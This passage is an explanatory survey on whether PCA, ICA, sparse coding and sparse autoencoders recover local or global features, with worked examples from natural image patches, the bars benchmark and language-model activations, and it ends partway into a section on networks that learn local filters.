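# Whether sparse dictionary methods recover local or global features in neural network activations

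## The data matrix, the methods and the meanings of "local"

Sparse dictionary methods are statistical techniques that rewrite each observation as a weighted sum of a few patterns learned from the data. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers developed them mostly in the 1990s, alongside the closely related independent component analysis (ICA), and applied them to images, sound and recordings of brain activity. In the 2020s they became a standard tool for interpretability researchers, who try to work out how artificial neural networks compute their outputs. A network's intermediate results are long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single number in a list often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are dictionary methods in the form of a small neural network, rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns. Researchers hope that each pattern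 stands for one thing that a person can name.

It is less clear whether such patterns describe small parts of the input or all of it. On images, a pattern might be a short edge in one corner or an entire face. On text, it might track a single word or the genre of a document. The difference matters because if a method returned small parts whatever the data looked like, finding them would be weak evidence about the network.

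### The data matrix

Each of these methods starts from a table of numbers, the data matrix X. One axis of the table lists variables, the quantities that someone measures every time. The other lists samples, the separate occasions of measuring. For 1,000 photographs of 100 pixels each, the natural choice is to treat the pixels as variables and the photographs as samples. With variables in the rows and samples in the columns, the methods look for two other tables whose product comes close to the first:

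X = AS

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) state the ICA model in this form in *Independent Component Analysis*, and the other methods fit it too. Each column of A is an atom, a learned pattern with one value for every variable. In the photograph example, an atom is a 100-pixel picture. Each column of S is the code of one sample, the list of weights for the atoms in it. A sample x is then s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + …, a weighted sum of atoms. Interpretability researchers usually call an atom, together with its weight in the code, a feature. They also use that word for the property of the input that the atom should correspond to.

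A method also needs a way to compute a sample's code. The simplest is to multiply each variable by a fixed number and add the results, using a set of numbers called a filter for each entry of the code. If A is square and invertible, the filters are the rows of its inverse, W = A⁻¹, and the code is s = Wx. Filters and atoms coincide when the atoms are orthogonal and have unit length. Otherwise they can look very different. For example, with two pixels and the atoms a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (1, 1), the code is s₁ = x₁ − x₂ and s₂ = x₂. The filter for a₁ uses both pixels although a₁ covers only one, and the filter for a₂ uses only one pixel although a₂ covers both. Anyone who reports that a method found local features therefore has to specify whether the atoms or the filters were local.

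For a language model, the variables are usually activation channels, the individual numbers in the activation, and the samples are token positions. A token is a word or a fragment of one. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applies ICA to language models and records one million token positions for each layer it analyses. It writes tokens as rows and channels as columns, which changes only the notation because the channels are still the variables. Its "reading map" holds the filters, which show when a component is active, and its "writing map" holds the atoms, which are used to compare ICA directions with those of SAEs and to edit activations.

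### What each method optimizes

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest and simplest of the methods. After subtracting the mean of each variable, it solves

minimize ‖X − AS‖² subject to AᵀA = I

where the double bars stand for the sum of squared entries and the condition makes the atoms orthogonal, with unit length. Rotating the atoms within the space they span leaves the error unchanged, so PCA settles the choice by taking the direction of greatest variance first, then the direction of greatest remaining variance, and so on. Only the pairwise correlations between variables enter the calculation. Jenatton, Obozinski and Bach (2009), in *Structured Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, name as one of its main shortcomings that the factors typically involve all of the original variables. On images, that means atoms that spread over the whole picture.

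ICA starts where the pairwise correlations run out. Its usual preparation is whitening, a linear change of axes after which all variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance. From then on correlations carry no further information, and all that remains is to choose a rotation. In two dimensions this is a single angle. ICA picks the rotation that makes the entries of the code as non-Gaussian as possible:

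maximize Σⱼ [E G(wⱼᵀx) − E G(ν)]² subject to WWᵀ = I

Here x is a whitened sample, wⱼ is a filter, E is an average over samples, ν is a standard Gaussian variable, and G is a function, such as log cosh, that is sensitive to more than the variance.

Non-Gaussianity helps identify independent sources because mixing them tends to make the result more Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Oja show this with excess kurtosis, which for a quantity y with mean zero and unit variance is E y⁴ − 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and high for a quantity that is usually near zero but occasionally large. Suppose two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, both have kurtosis κ. Any direction in the whitened data gives a mixture z₁s₁ + z₂s₂ with z₁² + z₂² = 1, and the mixture's kurtosis is (z₁⁴ + z₂⁴)κ. An even mixture has kurtosis κ/2 and a pure source has κ, so searching for the largest absolute kurtosis recovers the sources. This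 fails if the sources are Gaussian, because the whitened data then form a round cloud that looks the same under every rotation. In practice, kurtosis is also very sensitive to a few extreme samples, so Hyvärinen and Oja recommend functions like log cosh instead.

Sparse coding drops the requirement that atoms be orthogonal and adds a price for using them:

minimize ½‖X − AS‖² + λ Σ|sᵢⱼ| subject to ‖aⱼ‖ ≤ 1

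The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of all weights in the code, and it drives most of them to exactly zero. The length of the atoms is limited because longer atoms could otherwise rebuild the same data with smaller weights, and so with a smaller penalty. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2009) explains that a natural way to solve the problem is to alternate between finding the best code for each sample with the atoms fixed and improving the atoms with the codes fixed. A larger λ generally means fewer atoms per sample, although no formula links λ to the number of atoms in use.

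Sparse coding and ICA are closely related, although their formulas look different. The L1 penalty amounts to assuming that the entries of the code are independent and that their distributions have a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. ICA also tends to find components with these properties in natural signals. Foldiak and Endres (2008) note in *Sparse coding* that the two methods are formally equivalent under certain conditions.

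SAEs keep the objective of sparse coding but replace the search for each code with a single step:

s = g(Wx + b), x̂ = As + c, minimize Σ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|sⱼ|

The function g is often a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and b and c are constants the network learns. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs of this kind on small language models. They forced each filter to equal its atom, partly to avoid ambiguity about which to interpret. In many other SAEs, the two can differ.

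One step is much faster than running an optimization for every sample, but it restricts which codes are possible. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each choice of g builds in an assumption about the data. A ReLU SAE, for example, works best if a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. A TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest entries of the code and needs no penalty, uses the same number of atoms for every sample, however complicated. In the paper's experiments, SAEs missed concepts that did not fit their assumptions. What an SAE finds therefore depends partly on its design.

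### More atoms than variables

PCA can learn at most as many atoms as there are variables, because a space can't have more orthogonal directions than dimensions. Basic ICA has the same limit because it assumes that the matrix A is square and invertible, although Hyvärinen and Oja mention that researchers sometimes relax this assumption. Sparse coding and SAEs have no such limit. Mairal and colleagues give the example of image patches of 100 pixels and a dictionary of 200 atoms, of which each patch uses perhaps 10.

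A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than the data have dimensions. Olshausen and Field (1997) point out in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* that the atoms of such a dictionary necessarily overlap and are not linearly independent. Many codes can therefore reconstruct the same sample equally well, and the sparsity penalty determines which one is used.

Interpretability researchers want overcomplete dictionaries because of the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small ReLU networks. If superposition also occurs in language models, a method with one atom per channel cannot list every feature that a layer represents. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave their SAEs more atoms than channels, for instance twice as many.

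Two independent features can share one dimension if both are rarely on. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Let f₁ and f₂ be independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and suppose the network stores only the difference h = f₁ − f₂. When h is 1, only the first feature is on, and when h is −1, only the second is. When h is 0, either both are off or both are on, so a ReLU readout that assumes they are off is wrong with probability p². If each feature is on 1% of the time, this readout accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear readout accounts for at most 50%, however rare the features are. The survey therefore defines features as being in superposition when their directions overlap and some single decoder can still recover each feature to within a stated tolerance.

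Sparsity matters in this example because features can share a dimension with little interference only if they rarely occur together. Sparse codes describe data with such features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) accordingly describes SAEs as inverting the map from features to activations in the toy model.

However, the evidence for large networks is more indirect. *Toy Models of Superposition* says it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against. Shi and colleagues also report that SAEs whose atoms barely move from their random starting positions score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that the atoms match what the network represents.

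### Where the penalty falls

Sparse coding and SAEs penalize the number and size of the weights in the code S, but not the number of pixels that an atom covers. ICA similarly maximizes the non-Gaussianity of the code's entries and does not constrain the shape of the atoms. So none of these methods, in its usual form, makes atoms local by itself.

One can of course put a penalty on A instead. Jenatton and colleagues write the general problem with a separate penalty or constraint for each factor, and what statisticians call sparse PCA is a version that penalizes the atoms. Transposing the data matrix has much the same effect without any change to the method, since

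Xᵀ = SᵀAᵀ

After this step, the photographs are the variables and the pixels are the samples. The picture-shaped patterns, which were previously the atoms, now serve as the code, so the penalty applies to them.

The meaning of independence changes in the same way. With pixels as variables, two pixels are independent if knowing the value of one doesn't help predict the value of the other across images. With images as variables, two images are independent if knowing a pixel's value in one doesn't help predict its value in the other. Bartlett, Movellan and Sejnowski (2002), in *Face Recognition by Independent Component Analysis*, ran ICA on the same face photographs both ways and obtained clearly local patterns from only one of them.

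An image with four pixels in a row is enough to see why the choice matters. Let

p₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0) and p₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1)

be two local atoms, one for the left half of the image and one for the right. Let

g₁ = p₁ + p₂ = (1, 1, 1, 1) and g₂ = p₁ − p₂ = (1, 1, −1, −1)

be two global atoms, one for overall brightness and one for the contrast between the halves. Both pairs span the same plane, so each can rebuild any image in that plane exactly, and reconstruction error cannot decide between them. PCA may not decide either. If the brightness of the left half and that of the right half are uncorrelated and vary equally, every orthogonal pair in the plane explains the variance equally well.

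The L1 penalty does distinguish between the pairs. Scaling all atoms to unit length means dividing p₁ and p₂ by √2, and g₁ and g₂ by 2. The image 3·p₁ then needs a single local atom with weight 3√2, or about 4.24. With global atoms it equals 1.5·g₁ + 1.5·g₂, which takes two weights of 3, for a total of 6. The image 3·g₁ needs one global atom but both local ones, so its penalty is lower with the global pair.

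| Image | L1 cost with local atoms p₁, p₂ | L1 cost with global atoms g₁, g₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 3·p₁ = (3, 3, 0, 0) | 4.24 | 6 |
| 3·g₁ = (3, 3, 3, 3) | 8.49 | 6 |

Which pair of atoms is sparser across images therefore depends on the data. The local pair has the lower sparsity penalty if the halves of the image usually light up separately, and the global pair does if the whole image usually brightens at once. In a collection that mixes the two types of image at these sizes, the local pair has the lower total penalty once more than about 59% of the images are one-sided. An overcomplete dictionary can include all four atoms, so each image can use the one that fits it, with a penalty of 4.24 or 6. A large SAE could therefore contain both local and global atoms.

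Sparsity across pixels behaves differently because it depends only on the atoms. The absolute values in a unit-length atom sum to 1.41 for p₁ or p₂ and 2 for g₁ or g₂, so a penalty on this sum picks p₁ and p₂ for both types of image, provided that the collection varies over the whole plane. The local atoms then result from the analyst's choice of penalty and are weak evidence that the images consist of separate halves.

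Even a penalty on pixels only produces atoms with few pixels, which need not be adjacent. Swapping the second and third pixels in every image turns the atom p₁ into (1, 0, 1, 0), which is no longer connected, but leaves every cost in the example unchanged. In all four methods, reordering the variables or the samples leaves the objective unchanged because it has no term for position. If the atoms come out connected, the reason lies in the data. Bartlett and colleagues explain the local patterns in their faces by noting that most statistical dependencies are between nearby pixels. Alternatively, the penalty can include the layout. Jenatton and colleagues penalize groups of pixels on a grid, which forces the nonzero part of each atom into a rectangle or another convex shape.

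### Three questions about a feature

So far "local" has referred to the number and position of the pixels in an atom. People who study neural networks use the word for at least three properties, and a feature can have one without the others.

Features are usually called local or global according to how much of the input drives them. A local feature depends on a small, connected part of the input, such as a few neighbouring pixels or tokens. A global feature, such as a detector for whole faces or for a document's genre, depends on most of the input. The part of the input that drives a feature is its effective receptive field.

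A feature can depend on text beyond the tokens where it fires. Cunningham and colleagues describe a language model feature that is active on tokens inside parentheses. It fires at the current token, but whether that token is inside parentheses depends on an opening bracket that may be many words back. Someone who looks only at the highlighted tokens would underestimate how much text the feature needs. A feature that rarely fires isn't necessarily local either. A feature for court judgments might be inactive on almost all text and still depend on a full page whenever it fires.

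"Local" can also refer to how much of a concept's range a feature covers. For a continuous concept such as temperature, one feature's activation might rise steadily from cold to hot, while another feature responds only to mild weather. Several features of the second kind, each responding to a different band of temperatures, can together cover the whole range. How much of the range a feature covers has no fixed relation to the amount of input it depends on, since a single number or a long description of a summer afternoon could convey the same temperature.

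Local coding is an older term from neuroscience, with a different meaning of "local". Foldiak and Endres define a local code as one in which a separate unit or small set of units represents each item. A dense code uses the whole population of units for every item, and sparse codes lie between the two. With 100 units that are either on or off, a code can represent 100 items if exactly one unit is on for each item, 4,950 if exactly two are on, and 2¹⁰⁰ if any combination is allowed. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) applies the same contrast between local and distributed coding to artificial networks.

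Local coding concerns how many units represent an item, not how large the item is. The traditional example is the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. It would be a perfect case of local coding, but it would also be a global feature if it responded only when her entire face was visible. Similarly, if an SAE achieved one atom per concept, those concepts could still be local or global in the input.

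### Why activation channels are different

Activation channels do not have neighbours in the way that pixels on a grid or tokens in a sequence do. Channel 17 is no closer to channel 18 than to channel 400, and a map of an atom's weights across channels does not show which part of an image or text the atom describes.

Counting the channels that an atom uses does not help much either. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that each occupy one neuron. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the features remain orthogonal and no information is lost. Many studies also take their activations from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. Cunningham and colleagues see little reason to expect features to line up with single channels there. Transposing the matrix would therefore not do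 for activations what it does for photographs, because it would move the penalty onto the channels and favour atoms that use few of them, and those atoms might be as global in the text as any others.

In the usual arrangement, the sample axis is the one with neighbours, because the samples are token positions. The penalty on the code makes each feature fire on few positions, but, as with the shuffled pixels, the objective doesn't depend on whether those positions are adjacent. Liu and Han draw their positions at random from documents, so most of the sequence is missing from the matrix. Each activation still depends on everything the model has read up to that point, and a single column of the matrix can reflect one token or a thousand.

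Finding out which requires going back to the input, for example by removing or replacing parts of the text or image and checking whether the feature still responds. Liu and Han define their effective receptive field along these lines, as a measure of how much text a direction needs before it activates. Hindupur and colleagues instead use "receptive field" to mean the region of activation space in which a feature is on. For a ReLU SAE, that region is always half of the space, on one side of a flat boundary, whether the feature responds to a comma or to the topic of a whole book.

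## Natural image patches: edges from sparse coding and ICA

The association between sparsity and local features comes from work on photographs, where you can see how much of the image each atom covers. In the 1990s, neuroscientists wanted to explain simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that each respond to an edge or bar of one orientation in one small part of the visual field. Two experiments, one with sparse coding and one with ICA, produced patterns similar to those edges and bars from photographs alone.

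### The two founding experiments

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field cut 16×16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. The 256 pixels were the variables and the patches were the samples. Starting from random patterns, they learned 192 atoms over about 400,000 patch presentations. They minimized the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on each weight s in the code that grew as log(1 + s²). A penalty on |s| gave similar results.

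They filtered the photographs first. Any image is a sum of waves, some coarse and some fine, and in natural scenes the coarse waves have the largest amplitudes. Without a filter, these would dominate the squared error. The filter multiplies a wave with f cycles per picture by

R(f) = f · exp(−(f/200)⁴)

The first factor strengthens fine waves, which roughly whitens the image. The second removes the finest waves, where the rectangular pixel grid causes artefacts.

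Apart from a few coarse patterns, the atoms became short edges, each with its own position, orientation and scale. The code also became sparser. The kurtosis of the weights rose from 7 with the initial random atoms to 20, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. Olshausen and Field described this work at greater length in their 1997 paper on overcomplete dictionaries.

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, used ICA on 17,595 patches of 12×12 pixels from four pictures of trees, leaves and similar scenes. They whitened the patches and then learned a 144×144 matrix of filters W. Their algorithm passes each entry of the code through an S-shaped function g and maximizes the joint entropy of the results. Up to a constant, this means

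maximize log|det W| + Σⱼ E log g′(wⱼᵀx)

The first term keeps the filters from collapsing onto one another. For the logistic function they used, log g′(u) is close to −|u| when |u| is large, so the second term works much like the L1 penalty in sparse coding. Brain imaging researchers later disputed whether ICA's results come from independence or from sparsity.

*Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, a conference version of the paper, classifies the 144 filters by eye as one that measures overall brightness, 106 oriented edges and 37 small checkerboards. Training from random starting points or on unwhitened patches gave similar results but took longer.

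In both experiments, a feature could be no larger than the patch. A 16×16 patch covers about 0.1% of a 512×512 photograph, so a "global" atom here is one that fills a patch, and neither method could have learned a feature as large as a tree. Harpur (1997) trained a similar network on 8×8 patches of Olshausen and Field's photographs and points out that much of the redundancy in images lies at distances far beyond 8 pixels, where his network could not find it.

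### Why PCA gives waves

PCA on such patches produces patterns that fill the whole patch, because the statistics of natural images are about the same at every position. A photographer might have pointed the camera slightly further left, so no pixel in a random patch is special, and the covariance of two pixels depends only on the distance and direction between them.

The calculation is simplest for a single row of pixels whose ends join to form a ring. Let c(d) be the covariance of two pixels that are d steps apart. The principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the patterns that the matrix only rescales. Applying the matrix to a wave cos(kj), where j numbers the pixels and k sets how fine the wave is, gives for pixel i

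Σⱼ c(i − j) cos(kj) = Σ_d c(d) cos(ki − kd) = [Σ_d c(d) cos(kd)] · cos(ki)

The last step expands cos(ki − kd) into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part adds up to zero because pixels d steps to the left and d steps to the right have the same covariance. The result is the same wave multiplied by the number in square brackets, so the wave is an eigenvector whatever the covariances are, and that number is its variance. The same holds for sine waves, and in two dimensions for waves in any direction. In a real patch the ends do not join, so the components are only approximately waves.

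*Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) studies networks that learn local filters without a sparsity penalty. Its model of images has the same property, which makes the covariance matrix circulant. A wave has the same amplitude all the way around the ring, so PCA would return global patterns even if every photograph consisted of tiny, separate objects.

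Olshausen and Field demonstrated this with a control. They shifted the sine waves that make up their images by random amounts but kept the amplitudes, which turns a photograph into cloudy noise without edges. The principal components of the noise looked identical to those of the original photographs. Some of the first components resemble oriented edges, but since they also appear in the noise, they can't be due to edges in the scenes.

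An edge is a sum of many waves whose rises line up at one place. The covariance matrix does not capture this alignment, because it contains only the strength of each wave. The alignment is also why waves are a poor sparse code for photographs. Representing a patch with one short edge in a corner takes either a single edge-shaped atom or many waves that add up along the edge and cancel everywhere else.

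### One covariance matrix, three sets of filters

PCA's waves are uncorrelated, but so are the outputs of many other filters. If C is the covariance matrix of the patches, a matrix of filters W whitens them whenever

WᵀW = C⁻¹

If one W satisfies this equation, any rotation of it does too. For a patch of 144 pixels, that leaves 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 angles free.

PCA chooses decorrelating filters by requiring them to be orthogonal. Zero-phase whitening, which Bell and Sejnowski call ZCA, requires the filter matrix W to be symmetric, so W = C^(−1/2), where C is the pixel covariance matrix. Each ZCA filter is centered on one pixel and subtracts the part of that pixel's value that can be predicted from the surrounding pixels.

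A ring of four pixels shows how different the results can be. If every pixel has variance 1, neighbours have covariance 0.4 and opposite pixels have covariance 0.2, PCA gives four waves with variances 2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. Dividing each wave by its standard deviation gives a whitening filter.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsest PCA filter | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
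| Finest PCA filter | 0.79 | −0.79 | 0.79 | −0.79 |
| ZCA filter for pixel 1 | 1.13 | −0.22 | 0.01 | −0.22 |
| ZCA atom for pixel 1 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Both PCA filters use all pixels equally. The ZCA filter has a strong centre and a weak negative surround, and it gives almost no weight to the opposite pixel. On the photographs, Bell and Sejnowski likewise obtained ZCA filters with a centre one pixel wide, all identical except for their position. The PCA and ZCA filters follow from the same covariance matrix, so correlations alone don't determine whether the data is local or global.

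ICA sets the free angles to make the components of the code as independent as possible. On the photographs, this produced oriented edge filters, which are between the other two kinds of filter in size.

| Method | Filters | Mean kurtosis of the code |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Waves across the patch | 3.74 |
| ZCA | Single pixels with a surround | 4.5 |
| ICA | Mostly short, oriented edges | 10.04 |

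The edges and the ZCA filters are both local, but the edges are better evidence about photographs. ZCA depends only on the covariance matrix, so it would return the same filters for Olshausen and Field's cloudy noise. ICA would find almost no non-Gaussian structure in that noise, because a sum of many waves with random shifts is close to Gaussian. The edges ICA finds in photographs therefore depend on how waves align in real scenes.

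### Filters, atoms and incomplete whitening

ICA results also depend on whether one looks at filters or atoms. The two are the same on whitened patches, where the matrix W is a rotation. In the original pixels, the filters become WC^(−1/2) and the atoms become C^(1/2)Wᵀ. Multiplying by C^(−1/2) sharpens the filters, while multiplying by C^(1/2) blurs the atoms. Similarly, the ring's ZCA filter subtracts the neighbouring pixels, while the matching atom spreads over them.

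Bell and Sejnowski report that their filters were local but their edge-like atoms were not, since the atoms had nonzero values all over the patch. They add that "localized" is ambiguous here, because most of an atom's contrast still lay along one oriented strip, which is not true of PCA's waves. When they ran the same algorithm on Olshausen and Field's filtered photographs, the difference in preprocessing alone made the atoms local, and they appeared at several scales.

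The well-known pictures of sparse coding atoms also show atoms of filtered images. Translating these atoms back into the original pixels would strengthen their low-frequency components and spread the atoms over a larger area. Sparse coding finds each code by optimization, so it has no fixed filters to compare with the atoms. Olshausen and Field instead presented a single bright spot at each position in turn and recorded how each entry of the code responded. The resulting maps closely resembled the atoms.

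Their filter also did not whiten the images completely, so coarse waves kept more variance than fine ones. If the amplitudes in a scene fall off as 1/f, the factor f cancels the fall exactly, but the second factor cuts a wave of 200 cycles to 37% of its amplitude and one of 256 cycles, the finest that 512 pixels can hold along one axis, to 7%.

Brito and Gerstner (2016) show in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation* that sparse coding and many forms of ICA, when they learn step by step, all change a filter w roughly in proportion to x·f(wᵀx), where x is the input patch and f is a nonlinear function that differs between methods. This rule moves w towards the filter with the largest average of F(wᵀx), where F is the integral of f. On fully whitened patches, every filter output has the same variance, so a filter can raise this average only through the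 shape of its output distribution, usually by having heavier tails. On partly whitened patches, a filter can also raise the average by increasing its output variance, and the directions with the most variance are coarse waves.

In simulations with the original, incomplete whitening, a network of four model neurons learned patterns that covered most of the patch, much like principal components. With 50 neurons, and more so with 1,000, inhibition between neurons forced them to represent different things, and more local patterns appeared. Brito and Gerstner conclude that the incomplete whitening made the receptive fields in the original sparse coding model larger. On fully whitened patches, even a single neuron learned a local edge, so overcompleteness isn't necessary for locality.

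The choice of nonlinear function mattered much less. Brito and Gerstner compared a local edge, an edge across the whole patch and a random pattern under five functions from the literature, including three from sparse coding and one from ICA. The local edge scored highest under all five, and the best width was 3 to 4 pixels in a 16×16 patch. Reversing the sign of the function made the rule select for the lightest tails instead, and it learned random patterns. For a given set of photographs, the size of the features depends more on whitening and the number of atoms than on the choice between sparse coding and ICA.

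### Causes that run across the image

Artificial images can be used to test whether these methods find large features when the data contain them, because their true causes are known, unlike those of photographs. Olshausen and Field tested their algorithm on three collections of artificial images before turning to photographs. In one collection, each image was a sum of a few gratings, which are regular stripes that fill the entire patch, and the algorithm recovered the gratings. It also recovered single pixels from images made of a few bright pixels. Sparse coding can therefore learn fully global atoms if only a few are present at a time.

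The standard test of this kind is the bars benchmark, which Peter Földiák introduced in its usual form in 1990. Each image is 8×8 pixels and can contain any of 16 horizontal and vertical bars, each one pixel wide and spanning the image. Each bar appears independently with probability 1/8. A pixel where two bars cross is as bright as any other pixel in a bar.

An L1 penalty on the code should favour whole bars. With atoms of unit length, the penalty for an image of one bar is √8, or about 2.83, if the dictionary contains the bar, and 8 if it contains only single pixels. But the model assumes that images are sums of atoms, which is false where bars cross, so the fit gets worse as the bars overlap more.

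*Learning Image Components for Object Recognition* (Spratling, 2006) compared several versions of non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates the data matrix by the product AS, with no negative numbers in A or S. The methods had 32 atoms to find 16 bars, and Spratling averaged the results over 25 runs. Many versions of NMF learned bars with missing pixels. Most versions did considerably better when Spratling changed the images so that brightness added up where bars crossed, or so that horizontal and vertical bars never appeared together, which suggests that the missing pixels were largely due to the crossings.

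Three versions found every bar in every run when trained on 400 images. One was non-negative sparse coding, which penalizes the code. The other two fixed the sparseness of the atoms at a moderate level, and one of them also constrained the code. So constraining the atoms does not always break features into fragments, although Spratling found that the constraint's setting could determine whether a version found all the bars or none. Penalizing the code did not always work either, since another version that did so performed poorly on everything except the additive images.

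Harpur's network also solved the benchmark, using no sparsity penalty and requiring only that the code and the atoms contain no negative numbers. On a similar task with small squares, crosses and diagonal lines, the network found all the shapes when brightness added up where they overlapped. When it did not, the network learned most of the lines as two pixels long instead of three.

PCA and ICA performed worse on a smaller version, with 5×5 pixels and ten bars that each appeared with probability 1/5. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1998), in *Feature extraction through LOCOCODE*, report that PCA returned patterns without recognizable structure. JADE, an ICA algorithm, made some bars recognizable with ten components but did not separate them, and with 15 components it found none. LOCOCODE, an autoencoder that favours weights which need little precision, recovered all ten bars and switched off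 its 15 surplus units, even when the images were noisy. Although only LOCOCODE separated all the bars, its reconstruction error on clean images was only slightly lower, at 0.081 compared with 0.086 for PCA and 0.084 for ICA with ten components.

JADE's failure says little about ICA in general, because the test violates its assumptions in at least three ways. First, the bars do not add up where they cross. Second, even if they did, the ten bars would span only nine dimensions, because the five horizontal bars and the five vertical bars both sum to the full square, whereas basic ICA needs linearly independent atoms. Third, JADE relies on fourth-order statistics such as kurtosis. The excess kurtosis of a source that is on with probability p and otherwise off is

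1/(p(1 − p)) − 6

The excess kurtosis is 0.25 at p = 1/5, close to a Gaussian's value of zero. It rises to 3.14 at p = 1/8, which the standard benchmark uses.

Gerhard, Savin and Triesch (2009) built a different ICA-like network with simple learning rules that learned local edges from natural images and also solved Földiák's benchmark. Together with the gratings, this is good evidence against the idea that such methods return small parts regardless of the data.

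The bars are a fairly mild test of global features, though, because each is as long as the image but covers only an eighth of it. Spratling also made 16×16 images in which one bar in each direction was nine pixels wide and covered 56% of the image. These two wide bars were particularly hard to learn. None of the NMF versions found all the bars reliably, and non-negative sparse coding found them all in only one of 25 runs. A neural network that Spratling helped develop, in which units block each other's inputs, found them all in 18 of 25. For most versions of NMF, Spratling attributes the failure to the large overlaps, which the additive model cannot describe. Methods that assume additive images may therefore miss large features in scenes where objects cover one another, even if their penalty would favour such features.

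### How much redundancy the edges remove

Both founding experiments began from the idea that the visual system should remove redundancy, so that different neurons do not encode the same information. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, describe why edges seemed to confirm this idea. PCA removes only correlations and does not produce oriented filters, whereas ICA also reduces higher-order dependencies and does produce them. This made it seem that simple cells are oriented because orientation reduces redundancy.

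Bethge (2006), in *Factorial coding of natural images*, measured the reduction using multi-information, which is the sum of the entropies of the code's entries minus the entropy of the whole code. It is zero if the entries are independent. Bethge compared ICA with PCA, zero-phase whitening, a randomly chosen whitening basis and other transforms on patches from 2×2 to 16×16 pixels. Among all the transforms that remove correlations, the differences were 5% or less. The extra gain from ICA was always below 2%. Edges are therefore only slightly better by ICA's own objective than patterns of a completely different shape.

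Variation in contrast helps explain why. In a patch of clear sky nearly every filter gives a small output, and in a patch of leaves many give a large one. The outputs therefore depend on each other, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence. Variation in contrast also gives the outputs heavy tails whatever the filters' shape, which is why even the outputs of PCA's wave-shaped filters had a kurtosis of 3.74 in Bell and Sejnowski's experiment.

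Defenders of sparse coding can reply that it aims for a code with few large entries rather than strict independence. Bell and Sejnowski note that Olshausen and Field's method does not force the entries to be independent or even uncorrelated. Edges give a much sparser code than waves, with a kurtosis of about 10 in the ICA experiment.

A second reply is that Bethge tested linear transforms, whereas sparse coding finds its codes by optimization and accepts a small error. Harpur obtained a much larger gain with sparse coding. On 8×8 patches of one filtered photograph, the summed entropy of the 64 individual entries was 199.0 nats for the raw pixels (a nat is about 1.44 bits), 163.8 for PCA and 135.0 for his sparse code. This suggests that sparse coding removed nearly as much redundancy again as PCA had. But the comparison favours the sparse code, which reconstructed the patches with an error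 of 0.7% of the variance, while PCA's error was zero. When a filter has made the finest waves very weak, a code can save many nats by describing them slightly inaccurately. Harpur also mentions that computing the code exactly, by inverting the matrix of atoms, produced many large values and destroyed the sparseness. The larger gain therefore depends on tolerating some error, so his figures are compatible with Bethge's.

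A small advantage can still single out one set of axes, which is the most important reply for the question of feature size. Brito and Gerstner's local edge ranked first under all five functions, and ICA reached similar filters from different random starts. Local edges are thus a reproducible property of whitened photographs, but they are much weaker evidence that photographs consist of independent edges, because the outputs of ICA's edge filters still depend strongly on one another.

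## Networks that learn local filters without a sparsity penalty

Sparse coding and ICA both learn short edges from photographs, but both also search for codes with a few large entries, so those experiments alone can't show whether the edges are short because of the objective or because of the photographs. One test is to train a network for another purpose, without rewarding sparse or independent outputs, and check whether its filters still become local.

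Image classifiers seem to learn local filters without a sparsity penalty. The first-layer filters of AlexNet, a 2012 network trained to name objects in photographs, include short, oriented edges. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) point out in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* that these edges resemble the filters ICA learns from similar photographs. The researchers also followed three classifiers during training. The excess kurtosis of the first-layer outputs rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and AlexNet's edges formed at the same time. However, these networks are convolutional, so each first-layer filter covers only a small window of the image. A fairer test would use a fully connected network, in which every first-layer neuron receives every pixel.

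### Telling two correlation lengths apart

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, ran such a test on artificial images of 28×28 pixels. They first drew a cloudy Gaussian image z, in which nearby pixels have similar values, and then transformed each pixel:

x = ψ(gz)/Z(g)

The function ψ is S-shaped, and Z(g) keeps the variance of each pixel at 1. The image stays nearly Gaussian when the gain g is small. As g becomes large, most pixels move close to one of two extreme values, and sharp borders appear between light and dark areas.

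The images came in two classes that differed only in their correlation length, the distance over which pixels resemble each other, which was 2.8 pixels in one class and 5.6 in the other. A network with 100 hidden neurons was trained to tell the classes apart. Each neuron applied an S-shaped function to a weighted sum of all 784 pixels, and the network averaged the results to produce its output. Training minimized the squared error of this output, with new images at every step.

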